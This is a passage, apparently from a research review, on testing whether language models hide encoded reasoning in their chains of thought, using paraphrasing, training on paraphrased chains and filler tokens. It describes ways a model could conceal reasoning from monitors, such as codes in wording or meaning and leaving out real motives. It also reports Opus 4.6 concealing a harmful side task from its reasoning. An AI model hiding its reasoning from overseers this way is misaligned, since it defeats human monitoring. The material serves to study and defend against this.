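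The paraphraser may silently correct mistakes in the chain, and a judge may overlook these corrections or even approve of them, so mistakes need a separate check. One simple method is to plant known errors in a sample of chains and count how many remain after paraphrasing. Researchers can also confirm that the wording has changed by measuring how many words and phrases the two versions share, and check whether the layout and the order of the steps are still the same. Some hidden codes may remain even if all of these have changed. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* sets out different ways of hiding information in text and argues that paraphrasing by a language model can't reliably remove all of them.

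### Can the test find a code?

A "no effect" result means more if the same test has found an effect where one exists. Liu and colleagues built such a case. They used a fixed codebook to replace the numbers and key terms in reasoning chains with other words, then trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, on 5,000 of these chains for each of three puzzle types. The puzzles suited this purpose because they were hard to solve without a chain. In a preliminary check with another small model, accuracy was between 15% and 18% without a chain and at least 92% with one.

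They reworded whole chains and scored the effect on the probability of the model's original answer:

Para = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig),

where p_orig is the probability after the original chain and p_para the probability after the paraphrase. The score is 0 if the paraphrase makes no difference and approaches −1 as the answer becomes impossible. It is easy to misread, because it reacts strongly when the model is nearly certain. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 gives about −0.67, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 gives only −0.33. A strongly negative score can therefore go with a tiny loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing each model with the same model before the special training, instead of reading the score on its own.

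The test worked by that comparison, because the models that used the codebook became more sensitive to paraphrasing than the comparison model as training went on. But the signal was clearest early in training and later weakened, most visibly on a puzzle about finding the largest island in a grid. Liu and colleagues also had trouble teaching the code without lowering accuracy, which may have made some of the results less clear. The code was also easy to break because it depended on particular words, which a paraphraser changes, rather than on something like the order of the steps.

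### Longer chains and the role of doubt

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains before they answer, which gives the wording more opportunity to affect the answer. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They cut each model's own chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, had another model reword everything before the cut, and let the original model resume from there eight times. For comparison, they made six other kinds of edit, such as adding one correct step written by a different model or inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia.

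The table shows results for competition mathematics. A score of 1 means full recovery from the edit.

| Model | First 10% reworded | First 50% reworded | First 90% reworded | One step added at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
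| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Five of these seven models did clearly worse when the first tenth of their reasoning was paraphrased, and two hardly changed. Size doesn't explain the difference, since one of the five is as large as the two that hardly changed.

Rewording 90% of the chain did much less harm than rewording 10%. If the losses came from reasoning encoded throughout the chain, rewording more of it should have done more harm. Late paraphrases probably do less harm partly because a chain near its end has already reached the answer, which survives the paraphrase, as Lanham and colleagues feared. After an early paraphrase, the model still has nearly all of the reasoning left to do, and something about the new text makes it reason less well.

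Von Recum and colleagues think paraphrasing hurts performance because it removes some of the model's expressions of doubt. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" and then recheck their work. About 15% of sentences in the original chains expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in what the models wrote after it. Three of the smaller models also wrote chains about 60% shorter than their originals. In a follow-up on logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after a paraphrase of the first tenth of the chain raised scores by 3 points on average.

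This may not be settled, since QwQ-32B lost almost no accuracy even though rewording made its chains 44% shorter. The obvious next experiment is to tell the paraphraser to keep every expression of doubt and see whether the accuracy losses disappear.

If doubt is the explanation, the wording mattered but carried no hidden meaning, because any reader can understand "let me check". The paraphraser may also have changed more than the wording. In one published example, the original chain suggests that there might be a simpler way to represent a two-digit number. The paraphrase turns this tentative idea into a decision to use *N* for simplicity, so a model that continues from it has less reason to look at alternatives.

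The design also has weaknesses. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, which by itself biases the results towards a loss of accuracy. Most of their other edits changed a single step, while the paraphrase replaced all the text before the cut, so their effects aren't directly comparable. A sham edit that cut and restarted the chain at the same point without rewording it would have been a better baseline.

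A loss could also occur because the model notices the tampering and changes its behaviour. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this with four large open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B). They reworded the first half of the chain in a random half of the cases, warned the model that someone might have edited its reasoning, and asked it to say so if it noticed. The models mostly did no better than guessing. When told that one step had been reworded, they picked the right step only a few percent of the time. They were much better at finding an irrelevant sentence, succeeding between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time.

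So deliberate suspicion is an unlikely cause of the losses, at least in models like these. But a model can react to a change it can't report. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' internal states, and the classifiers could tell paraphrased reasoning from the model's own with up to 99.6% accuracy. The unfamiliar style is therefore clearly detectable inside the network, though it may not do any harm there.

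### Rewording while the model is still reasoning

After a single rewording, the model can still finish the chain in its own words. A stricter test rewords the chain as the model writes it. After each paragraph, the software pauses the model, a second model paraphrases the paragraph, and the first model continues from the paraphrase. Because the first model never builds on its original wording for longer than one paragraph, a code in that wording can't carry information across the whole chain. The software also has to discard the stored internal states of the original paragraph and compute new ones from the paraphrase. Otherwise, later tokens could still draw on the original wording.

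Sheffield and colleagues propose a version of this, called paraphrase invariance, as a requirement for reasoning models. A paraphraser would reword the whole chain so far after every step or every few steps. If the model's performance and behaviour stayed about the same, it would probably not depend on reasoning that people can't read. Developers could even keep the paraphraser in place after deployment. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that a model not trained to work this way may do moderately worse for harmless reasons, and that even strong paraphrasing can't exclude every code, because a model could hide its reasoning in the meaning of a text that seems to be about something else.

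Accuracy losses that have nothing to do with encoded reasoning can be large. In an exploratory experiment from 2025, a researcher asked a Claude model to split its thoughts into tagged blocks. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by 7 points without any rewording. A full paraphrase test with the same blocks would need this blocks-only run as its sham edit, because otherwise the 7-point drop could be mistaken for a sign of encoded reasoning.

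The experimenter therefore has to choose where to cut the chain. Paragraph breaks are the natural place, but reasoning models often put each equation on its own line, and a paraphraser can reword almost nothing in an isolated equation. Longer blocks disturb the model less, but they let it use a code over more text before the paraphraser rewrites it.

Repeated rewording can also change the meaning. If the whole chain goes through the paraphraser after every step, the first paragraph of a 20-step chain gets reworded about 20 times. If each pass independently preserved the meaning 98% of the time, the meaning would survive all 20 passes in only about two thirds of cases. Rewording each paragraph just once reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The model picks up the paraphraser's style, as it did in von Recum and colleagues' experiment, so the second paragraph is already partly an imitation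 of a paraphrase before the paraphraser rewords it. By the tenth paragraph, the text may have lost the doubts and double-checks the model would normally write, and accuracy may fall even though the chain never contained a code.

Alongside the sham run, a tester can compare light and heavy rewording of the same blocks. If accuracy drops with rewording but not in the sham run, the tester can next examine what the paraphraser removed, starting with expressions of doubt. The test is most informative when accuracy doesn't drop, because then the format, the style and any code that the paraphraser destroyed can't have mattered much.

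Napa and colleagues could not include the leading closed models because the public interfaces don't let users put text into the chain of thought. Only the developer can run this kind of test on those models. Developers can also train one model on the original reasoning and another on paraphrases, which avoids interrupting the model. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anthropic used that method in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6.

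## Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

If a model does worse after someone rewords its chain of thought, the cause may be a hidden code in the original wording or just the model's unfamiliarity with the new wording. Training a model on paraphrased chains removes most of this unfamiliarity. The experimenter has a second model paraphrase a reasoning model's chains, then trains one copy of a fresh model on the paraphrases and another copy, in the same way, on the original chains. Both copies then answer test questions without a paraphraser, and the experimenter compares their accuracy.

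On the baker's problem, a model trained this way would itself write something like "Six trays holding 14 rolls apiece come to 84" and continue from there. Because it has learned this style and writes the whole chain without interruption, the problems of rewording a chain during generation don't arise.

Training has another advantage. Sheffield and colleagues point out that if a paraphraser is used only occasionally, a model could do a long stretch of encoded reasoning and then state the result in plain words, which the paraphrase would preserve. A model trained on paraphrases has to produce such results without the encoded reasoning, so its accuracy should fall if that reasoning was necessary.

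The experiment tests a different model and never gives paraphrases to the model that wrote the chains. The comparison shows whether a model needs the information lost in paraphrasing to reach high accuracy. This is only indirect evidence about whether the original model used that information.

### Roger's experiment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 adapts this test from an experiment Roger published at the company in 2025. Roger started with 10,000 chains about mathematics, all leading to correct answers, from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a copy saved partway through training). Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them, and Roger trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the paraphrases. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A code would most likely develop during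 reinforcement learning, so the base model shouldn't know it already.

Roger normally gave the paraphraser the whole chain, along with rules that standardised the style. The paraphraser wrote in ordinary English and LaTeX because a base model might struggle to learn an unusual format. About 10% of the paraphrases were at least 25% shorter or longer than the originals, so Roger removed those paraphrases and their originals. The training also covered the final answers, but these were very short compared with the chains.

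Roger then tested the models on 1,500 questions from MATH. Roger's later calculations imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points between the model trained on paraphrases and the one trained on the originals. The difference between answering with and without a chain was more than 50 points, so the model trained on paraphrases retained about 97% or more of the benefit of the chain.

The paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning. In one published example, the original chain correctly finds that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then says "hang on" and checks the calculation. The paraphrase replaces "hang on" with "This is wrong". Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording removed expressions of doubt, whereas this paraphraser replaced doubt with a false claim of error. Models trained on such chains often used the phrase themselves. Since their accuracy hardly suffered, they had presumably learned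 to treat it as a cue to recheck. That is harmless on a trigonometry problem, but a person who took the phrase literally would misunderstand what the model was doing.

Roger also tried cutting each chain into several pieces and paraphrasing them separately, with a slightly different prompt. The style then varied more within a chain, and accuracy was slightly lower. The real loss was probably a little larger, because Roger hadn't filtered these paraphrases by length. The difference was small compared with the sampling error, but it appeared with several base models, so Roger expected it to hold up in a larger test. The result would be slightly worrying if accuracy fell because less consistent rewording destroys more of a code. But this rewording may also just produce worse text, since one published example contains "This doesn't help with X", although the problem has no X.

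Four weaker base models, labelled XL, L, M and S, scored far below the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model after the same training. Their scores differed little between training on originals and training on paraphrases. This result adds less than it seems to, because a weak model might fail to learn a code from 10,000 examples, which would leave the paraphraser nothing to remove.

### Deleted words, empty chains and counting

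A cruder way to damage a code is to delete words at random. Roger trained only base model L this way, on chains with 5% or 20% of their words deleted. Deleting 5% lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more.

Deletion also damages ordinary reasoning. The baker's chain depends on the numbers 84, 36 and 48. If each word has a 5% chance of being deleted, all three numbers remain 86% of the time, but at 20% they remain only 51% of the time. A model trained on such text also learns to leave out words in its own chains, so it has to solve new problems with numbers missing. Roger called the evidence ambiguous for this reason, and noted that base models have trouble imitating badly degraded text.

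Comparing the effect of deleting words from the originals with the effect of deleting them from the paraphrases is more useful. If the originals had contained a fragile code that the paraphraser destroyed, deletion should have hurt the originals more. Roger found no significant difference, which is mild evidence against a fragile code, though, again, model L may never have learned one.

Roger also trained models to answer after an empty chain, or after counting from 1 to 3,000. Both did poorly, and for model L counting was no better than answering directly. This is a fairer filler control than giving thousands of numbers to a model that wasn't trained on them, because training gives the model a chance to learn to compute over the filler. The extra tokens alone therefore can't explain the benefit of the chains, at least for model L on these problems. A more capable model might still make some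 use of the extra tokens.

### How much could a code have contributed?

A small gap between the two trained models doesn't prove that a code contributed little, because the paraphraser may have left most of the code intact. Roger dealt with this by estimating an upper limit. Let *E* be the number of percentage points that encoded reasoning adds to accuracy, and *f* the fraction of it that paraphrasing destroys. The expected gap between the models is then

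gap = f × E, so E = gap / f.

After looking at the paraphrases, Roger thought it very unlikely that they had broken less than a fifth of the links between wording and content. If *f* is at least 0.2, *E* is at most five times the gap, or about 7 points. Since the chain of thought raised accuracy by more than 50 points, encoded reasoning would account for at most about 14% of the gain.

Roger estimated the sampling error at about 1 point for each model but didn't include it in the limit, so the following extension is not Roger's. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 1.4 ± 2.8, or −1.4 to 4.2 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no loss to a loss three times the one observed. Multiplying the upper end by five gives a limit of 21 points, about two fifths of the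 chain's gain.

The table shows how much the limit depends on the assumed fraction.

| Fraction of the code's benefit destroyed | Limit using the observed gap of 1.4 (points) | Limit using the upper end of 4.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 | 4 |
| Half | 2.8 | 8 |
| A fifth | 7 | 21 |
| A tenth | 14 | 42 |

These limits are somewhat too pessimistic in one respect. As Roger pointed out, both models answered the same questions, so a paired analysis would give a narrower interval. If the correlation between their results on individual questions were 0.5, the standard error would be 1 point and the 21 would fall to about 17. But the calculation leaves out differences between training runs. Training the same model again on the same chains could easily change its accuracy a little, and repeating the whole experiment several times would show by how much.

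Roger said that a gap of about 5 points in a future model would be very concerning, because it would make it more likely that most of the reasoning was encoded. By the same formula, a 5-point gap would allow a contribution of up to 25 points, half of a 50-point gain. A test with 1,500 questions and one answer per question can only just distinguish a 5-point gap from the one Roger found, so anyone who wants to treat 5 points as a warning sign needs a larger test.

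The choice of a fifth is a judgement. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, it changed the paraphraser because the original too often copied large chunks of the text, which would leave a code in those chunks intact.

The formula also assumes that a code's benefit is proportional to how much of it survives, which may be wrong. If a code repeats everything several times, losing a fifth of it might not reduce accuracy, and its true contribution could be much larger than the limit. The limit would be far too high if each part of the code depends on the one before, because losing a fifth might then make the whole code useless. Roger called the argument a rough sketch and mentioned that a small amount of readable reasoning might produce most of the gain. In that case, a model could do a lot of its reasoning in code without the code adding much to its score.

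### Could the code survive the paraphrase?

The most important objection to the experiment is that a paraphraser may change the wording so consistently that a code survives in the new words. Suppose a model writes a numbered list whenever a calculation comes next, and a bulleted list otherwise. If the paraphraser always swaps the two formats, the type of list still predicts what follows. A model trained on the paraphrases could learn the reversed rule and do just as well. The code survives if the paraphrase is one-to-one, meaning that different originals always lead to different paraphrases.

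Roger replied that the paraphraser standardised the text and varied it at random. If the paraphraser turns every list into a bulleted list, or picks the type of list by chance, the type no longer predicts anything. The paraphraser ran at temperature 1, which keeps the model's normal randomness, so it could paraphrase the same text in different ways. Roger agreed that it was unclear how far the paraphrases had moved from a one-to-one translation. The upper limit above is an attempt to allow for this uncertainty.

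Paraphrasing pieces separately answers the objection better, because the paraphraser has less chance to be consistent across the whole chain. The slightly lower accuracy in that condition is therefore worth following up. A good experiment would paraphrase the same pieces once in a fixed style and once in a randomly changing style, and apply the same length filter to both. If accuracy fell only with the random style, the next step would be to check whether the text had become harder to follow.

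*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* notes that researchers have trained models to encode reasoning in their wording, and that paraphrasing has not always removed this code. It also notes that the base model may never learn the code from the original chains, even if the model that wrote them relied on it. The models trained on the original and paraphrased chains would then score about the same, because neither would have learned the code. One partial check is to compare the model trained on the originals with the model that wrote them. If it does nearly as well, it has probably learned whatever mattered in the chains. If it does much worse, similar scores for the two trained models are weak evidence about whether the chains contain a code.

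Roger also considered how a code could have helped without affecting the gap. During reinforcement learning, it might have helped the original model find good ways of reasoning, which the model then wrote out clearly enough to survive paraphrase. The new model would then learn them without the code. But Roger thought it would be surprising for a code to be useful during learning and then so easy to do without.

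A gap would also be hard to interpret, because the paraphraser might have dropped real steps or used a style that is hard for the base model to learn.

### A related paraphraser

One reader of Roger's work worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paraphraser, might recognise and preserve the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code because both models come from the same developer. Roger agreed that the choice wasn't ideal but would have been very surprised if the older model could do this. A practical reason for using it was that the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku was very reluctant to paraphrase long texts.

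Some evidence suggests that it matters how closely related the models are. In one experiment in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography*, a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 wrote encoded reasoning, and ordinary GPT-4.1 models benefited more from it than GPT-5 models did. GPT-5's stricter safeguards may partly explain the difference. The result also doesn't show that Roger's paraphraser preserved any code, because using part of a code is easier than keeping it intact while rewriting the text.

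Choosing an unrelated paraphraser solves only part of the problem. Sheffield and colleagues describe paraphrasing in general as a dilemma, because a weak model may miss important points, while a strong one, such as a copy of the model under test, might itself be untrustworthy and help preserve the hidden content.

### Mathematics and later models

Roger tested only mathematics, mainly because few other kinds of task benefit as much from a chain of thought. Developers also do a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, so if models start to encode their reasoning because English is an inefficient way to reason, they might well do so there first.

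Lanham and colleagues suggested that pressure for brevity, or penalties for some kinds of reasoning, could lead a model to write its reasoning in a code. All of Roger's chains came from runs with a fairly generous length limit. Roger thought the results mostly ruled out the idea that even mild limits on length would lead to a lot of hidden reasoning, but agreed that shorter chains would be worth testing. Roger also said that a model that loses reward when a monitor rates its chain poorly would be more interesting to study than one trained on mathematics.

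Roger's checkpoint was also an early one, and a code might develop later in training. Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on two much stronger models, with these settings:

| Model | Chains used for training | Paraphraser | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early checkpoint) | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH, 1,500 questions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025, 16 answers per question |
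| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | An internal mathematics benchmark, 16 answers per question |

In both repeats, the models trained on original chains performed very similarly to those trained on paraphrases. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its mathematical chains. The chains came from checkpoints before the final versions, but after most of the reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects that a code would develop gradually, so checkpoints that late should already show signs of one.

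The repeats make it less likely that Roger's result was peculiar to one model, but AIME 2025 has only 30 questions. Sixteen answers to each reduce the randomness in a model's score on those questions, but they don't make the questions more representative. If a model went from always solving one question to never solving it, its accuracy would fall by 3.3 points. With Roger's assumption of a fifth, that drop would raise the limit on encoded reasoning by 17 points.

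Anthropic also tried to keep the content of Opus 4.6's chains from affecting its rewards, although an error let the content affect them in less than 0.01% of training episodes. The model therefore had little direct incentive to disguise its reasoning, and the result isn't evidence of what would happen if a developer routinely penalised suspicious chains.

### When the meaning is the code

Paraphrasing can't remove a code carried by the meaning of the text. Roger was more worried about such codes than about codes in punctuation or layout, but guessed that current models make equally little use of both. The experiment supports this guess only for punctuation and layout, because paraphrased chains with a code in their meaning would train a model about as well as the originals.

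A model could also hide its reasoning in a more ordinary way, without a code. If it tends to avoid saying objectionable things but strongly favors a particular answer, it could write a respectable argument for that answer and leave out its real reason, as people often do. Another reader of Roger's work raised this possibility and pointed out that the model might reach the same answer from a paraphrase, because the argument would justify the answer just as well in other words.

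Anthropic makes a similar reservation about Claude Mythos Preview: even if its chains probably contain no encoded reasoning, the model may not always mention information that matters to a monitor. Opus 4.6 showed almost no loss when Anthropic trained its base model on paraphrased mathematics, but it often omitted such information in another test. When Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task without arousing suspicion, Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5.

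## Replacing the chain with filler

In a filler test, the filler uplift is accuracy with filler minus accuracy when the model answers immediately. It shows whether extra tokens help the model at all. The retained share shows how much of the gain from chain of thought those tokens can account for.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. The model solved 45.2% when it had to answer immediately, 51.0% after filler that counted from 1 to 300, and 90.6% when it had 12,000 tokens for reasoning. The 5.8-point gain from filler is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0000004), so the extra tokens do help this model. But the retained share, which is the gain from filler divided by the gain from reasoning, is only 5.8 / 45.4, or about 0.13. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt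 ran the reasoning condition mainly to check the answer key, and 12,000 tokens is much longer than the filler. Counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, however, so more filler wouldn't have closed the gap.

### Choosing the filler

The easiest way to keep information about the problem out of the filler is to use the same text for every question. Baherwani and colleagues kept even their random numbers and random tokens fixed across problems. A sequence that counts to 300 contains the baker's 12, but also every other whole number up to 300, so it doesn't indicate which one is right. It might still nudge a model towards whole numbers in that range, which is one reason to try a filler without numbers too. When Greenblatt tried this with Opus 4.5, rows of dots gave 50% and 300 words of lorem ipsum (mock-Latin placeholder text) gave 51%.

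| Text | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | . . . . . | Several dots may merge into one token |
| Counting | 1 2 3 4 5 | The numbers may influence a numerical answer |
| Word list | cat dog bear wolf | The model may carry on with the list instead of answering |
| Random tokens | xQ7 bR2 mK9 | The strange text may disturb the model |
| Off-topic prose | A paragraph from an encyclopedia | The text may distract the model or contain a useful fact |
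| The question again | How many bags does the baker fill? | The text carries information about the problem |

The order of the filler tokens can also matter. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, to recall a fact and add a number to it, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with dots, counting or the alphabet, but it levelled off about 10 points lower when they scrambled the numbers or letters. Testing only scrambled text would therefore underestimate how much filler can help this model.

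Repeating the question also adds tokens without adding reasoning, but unlike empty filler, those tokens carry information. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When a model first reads that a baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each, it can't yet use the fact that the question is about bags. When it processes the same words in a second copy, it can attend to the whole question. One reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that repetition in effect lets a model attend forwards. The second copy also feeds the numbers into the first layer again, closer to the point where the model answers. A gain from repetition may therefore come from a better reading of the question rather than from extra computation.

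Repeating the question helps some models more than counting does. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, ten copies of the question raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 25.0% to 33.3%, while counting to 100 raised it only to 26.2%, which could be chance. For Opus 4.5, the two methods gave nearly the same gain. Repetition is a useful condition to include, but classifying it as filler risks attributing to empty tokens a benefit that came from the repeated question.

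The length of filler is easy to misreport. Greenblatt's "300" means that the filler counts to 300, not that it is 300 tokens long. For the models Baherwani and colleagues tested, counting to 100 takes about 200 tokens, so they used each model's own tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) to make each kind of filler about the same number of tokens long.

Too much filler can lower accuracy. On the arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% without filler, 56.5% when the filler counted to 30, 58.7% at 100 and 55.5% at 1,000. GPT-4.1, which never gained much, fell from 15.8% without filler to 11.0% at 1,000. A test should cover several lengths, up to at least the length of the model's real chains. If the experimenter picks the length that scored best, the reported uplift should be measured on new questions, because the original score will partly reflect luck.

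Because attention only looks backwards, filler has to come after the question for the model to work on the question at those positions. Filler placed before the question makes a good sham edit: the prompt contains the same odd text, but the filler positions can't take in anything about the problem. Baherwani and colleagues tried both with Opus 4.5, using the word "pause" repeated many times:

| Task | No filler (%) | Filler before the question (%) | Filler after the question (%) |
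|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 71.8 | 73.4 | 80.7 |
| Nested arithmetic | 45.8 | 44.2 | 52.5 |

Nearly all the gain disappears when the filler comes before the question, so a longer or stranger prompt can't account for most of it. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler in that position.

Most recent tests put solved examples in the prompt, with filler between each question and its answer. Brauer and colleagues used five examples, and Greenblatt used ten. The examples show the model that it should give only the answer after the filler. Examples can greatly improve accuracy even without filler. In Baherwani and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-397B got none of the four-digit multiplications right without examples and 90.6% right with ten, so a score of zero without examples is not evidence about what filler can do.

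Finally, either the experimenter or the model can write the filler. In principle the choice shouldn't matter, because identical tokens in the same place lead to the same internal states whoever wrote them. Opus 4.5 scored 82.0% on multiplication when it wrote its own "pause" tokens, close to the 80.7% it scored with supplied ones. In practice, a model asked to write filler may stop early, skip a number or start reasoning in words. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight reasoning model, followed Brauer and colleagues' instruction to write filler in only 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. An experimenter who supplies the filler doesn't have to decide how to treat the other 29%.

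### The early null results

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called their dots condition "variable compute only". The examples in their prompt showed a row of dots before each answer, with one dot for each character of the equation. The table gives results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, except in the robot-planning row, which gives results for PaLM, a larger Google model.

| Task | Answer at once (%) | Dots (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
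|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 6.5 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| Simpler word problems (MAWPS) | 43.2 | 41.3 | 57.9 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5 | 61.6 | 85.8 |
| Planning a robot's actions (PaLM) | 80.8 | 74.2 | 91.7 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 5.8 | 7.2 | 77.5 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 49.0 | 50.7 | 99.6 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the chain raised accuracy by 72 and 51 points, and dots reproduced almost none of that gain. The strings of dots were short, however. The baker's equation, (6 × 14 − 36) / 4, has 11 characters without spaces, so it would get 11 dots, possibly merged into even fewer tokens. The number of dots also depended on the problem, so a long string could hint at a long calculation. But a hint could only have helped the model, so it doesn't weaken a null result.

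In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a chain helps only because its length gives the model extra computation. They replaced the chain with repeated " ..." tokens, increasing the number in steps of five from zero to the length of the longest of the 100 chains they had collected for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of their eight tasks. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly with longer filler, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. They concluded that extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of the chain. This is convincing only for AQuA, since the chain gave little benefit on the other tasks. Their prompt also had no solved examples to show the model what to do after the filler.

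In the same year, another researcher tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and had the models write the filler themselves. Only GPT-4 improved. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often got even the filler wrong, for example by skipping a number when counting to 20. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K, and did so again with a slightly different prompt, but it showed little or no clear gain on addition, greatest common divisors and number sequences. One reader suggested that odd text might disrupt GPT-4's habits from chat training, which would help without any computation over the filler. The gain may also have been specific to GSM8K, which was part of GPT-4's training data. Greenblatt later found no uplift for GPT-4 on competition problems (16.6% without filler and 16.9% with it) or on arithmetic (10.5% and 10.3%).

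### Gains in newer models

Greenblatt first had to find problems that newer models hadn't memorised. Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of the problems in well-known competition sets, and it did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which suggests that it was recalling the answers. Greenblatt therefore collected about 600 problems from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, about 250 from Hungarian high-school competitions, and a few from other sources. The arithmetic set consisted of generated expressions with five to seven operations. For the competition problems, the filler was a count to 300 and the repeated question appeared five times. For arithmetic, the filler was a count to 100 and the question appeared ten times. The next table shows how many points each model gained or lost.

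| Model | Competition, filler | Competition, question repeated | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +7.0 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.7 | +7.5 | +13.6 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
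| DeepSeek V3 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The 2023 conclusion no longer holds for the strongest Claude and Gemini models. Most changes of a point or two in the table could be chance, but the large gains and Gemini 3 Pro's 21-point loss are not. The cause of that loss is unclear. The same model gained from filler on competition problems, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained almost 11 points on similar arithmetic. An experimenter who tested Gemini 3 Pro on only one task could have concluded that filler was very useful to it or very harmful, depending on the task.

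Greenblatt estimated how long each competition problem would take a strong high-school student. Repeating the question let capable models solve problems that would take a student about 1.3 times as long, and the benefit of filler levelled off at about the same size. Weaker models benefited less from filler or not at all. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) also reports gains in models without special training, but the smaller models in that study benefited more, so size alone doesn't predict which models benefit.

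Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and filler may have helped only with that part. Brauer and colleagues' results suggest a wider effect. One of their tasks is to give the last letter of an Indian state capital's name, which requires no arithmetic, and filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 61% to 70%. On systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0%, and that of Kimi K2 from 18.4% to 36.4%. These gains are much larger than DeepSeek V3's on Greenblatt's problems, so the benefit of filler depends at least as much on the task as on the model.

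### Could the prompt explain the gain?

Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. A reader asked whether that sentence, or the general impression that a correct answer was important, might be responsible for the improvement. Greenblatt then ran four versions of the prompt with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
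|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2 |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1 |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4 |
| Filler, described as distractor tokens | 51.1 |
| No filler, but a promise that it would follow | 45.8 |

The filler raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points whatever the prompt called it, and the promise alone had almost no effect. Baherwani and colleagues also removed the explanation from their prompt, and Opus 4.5 still gained 9.0 points on multiplication, compared with 8.9 with the explanation.

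These results rule out the wording of the instructions as the main cause in Opus 4.5. The filler could still act as a cue, for example if models have learned that answers after a long gap tend to be more careful. Filler before the question had little effect. It would provide some of the same cue, but it doesn't put a gap between the question and the answer. Settling this requires evidence from inside the network of what the model does at the filler positions.

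### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and working out nested arithmetic expressions, with 1,000 problems for each task. The prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler (%) | Change | Multiplication, without and with filler (%) | Change |
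|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 → 91.7 | +30.0 | 65.7 → 72.8 | +7.1 |
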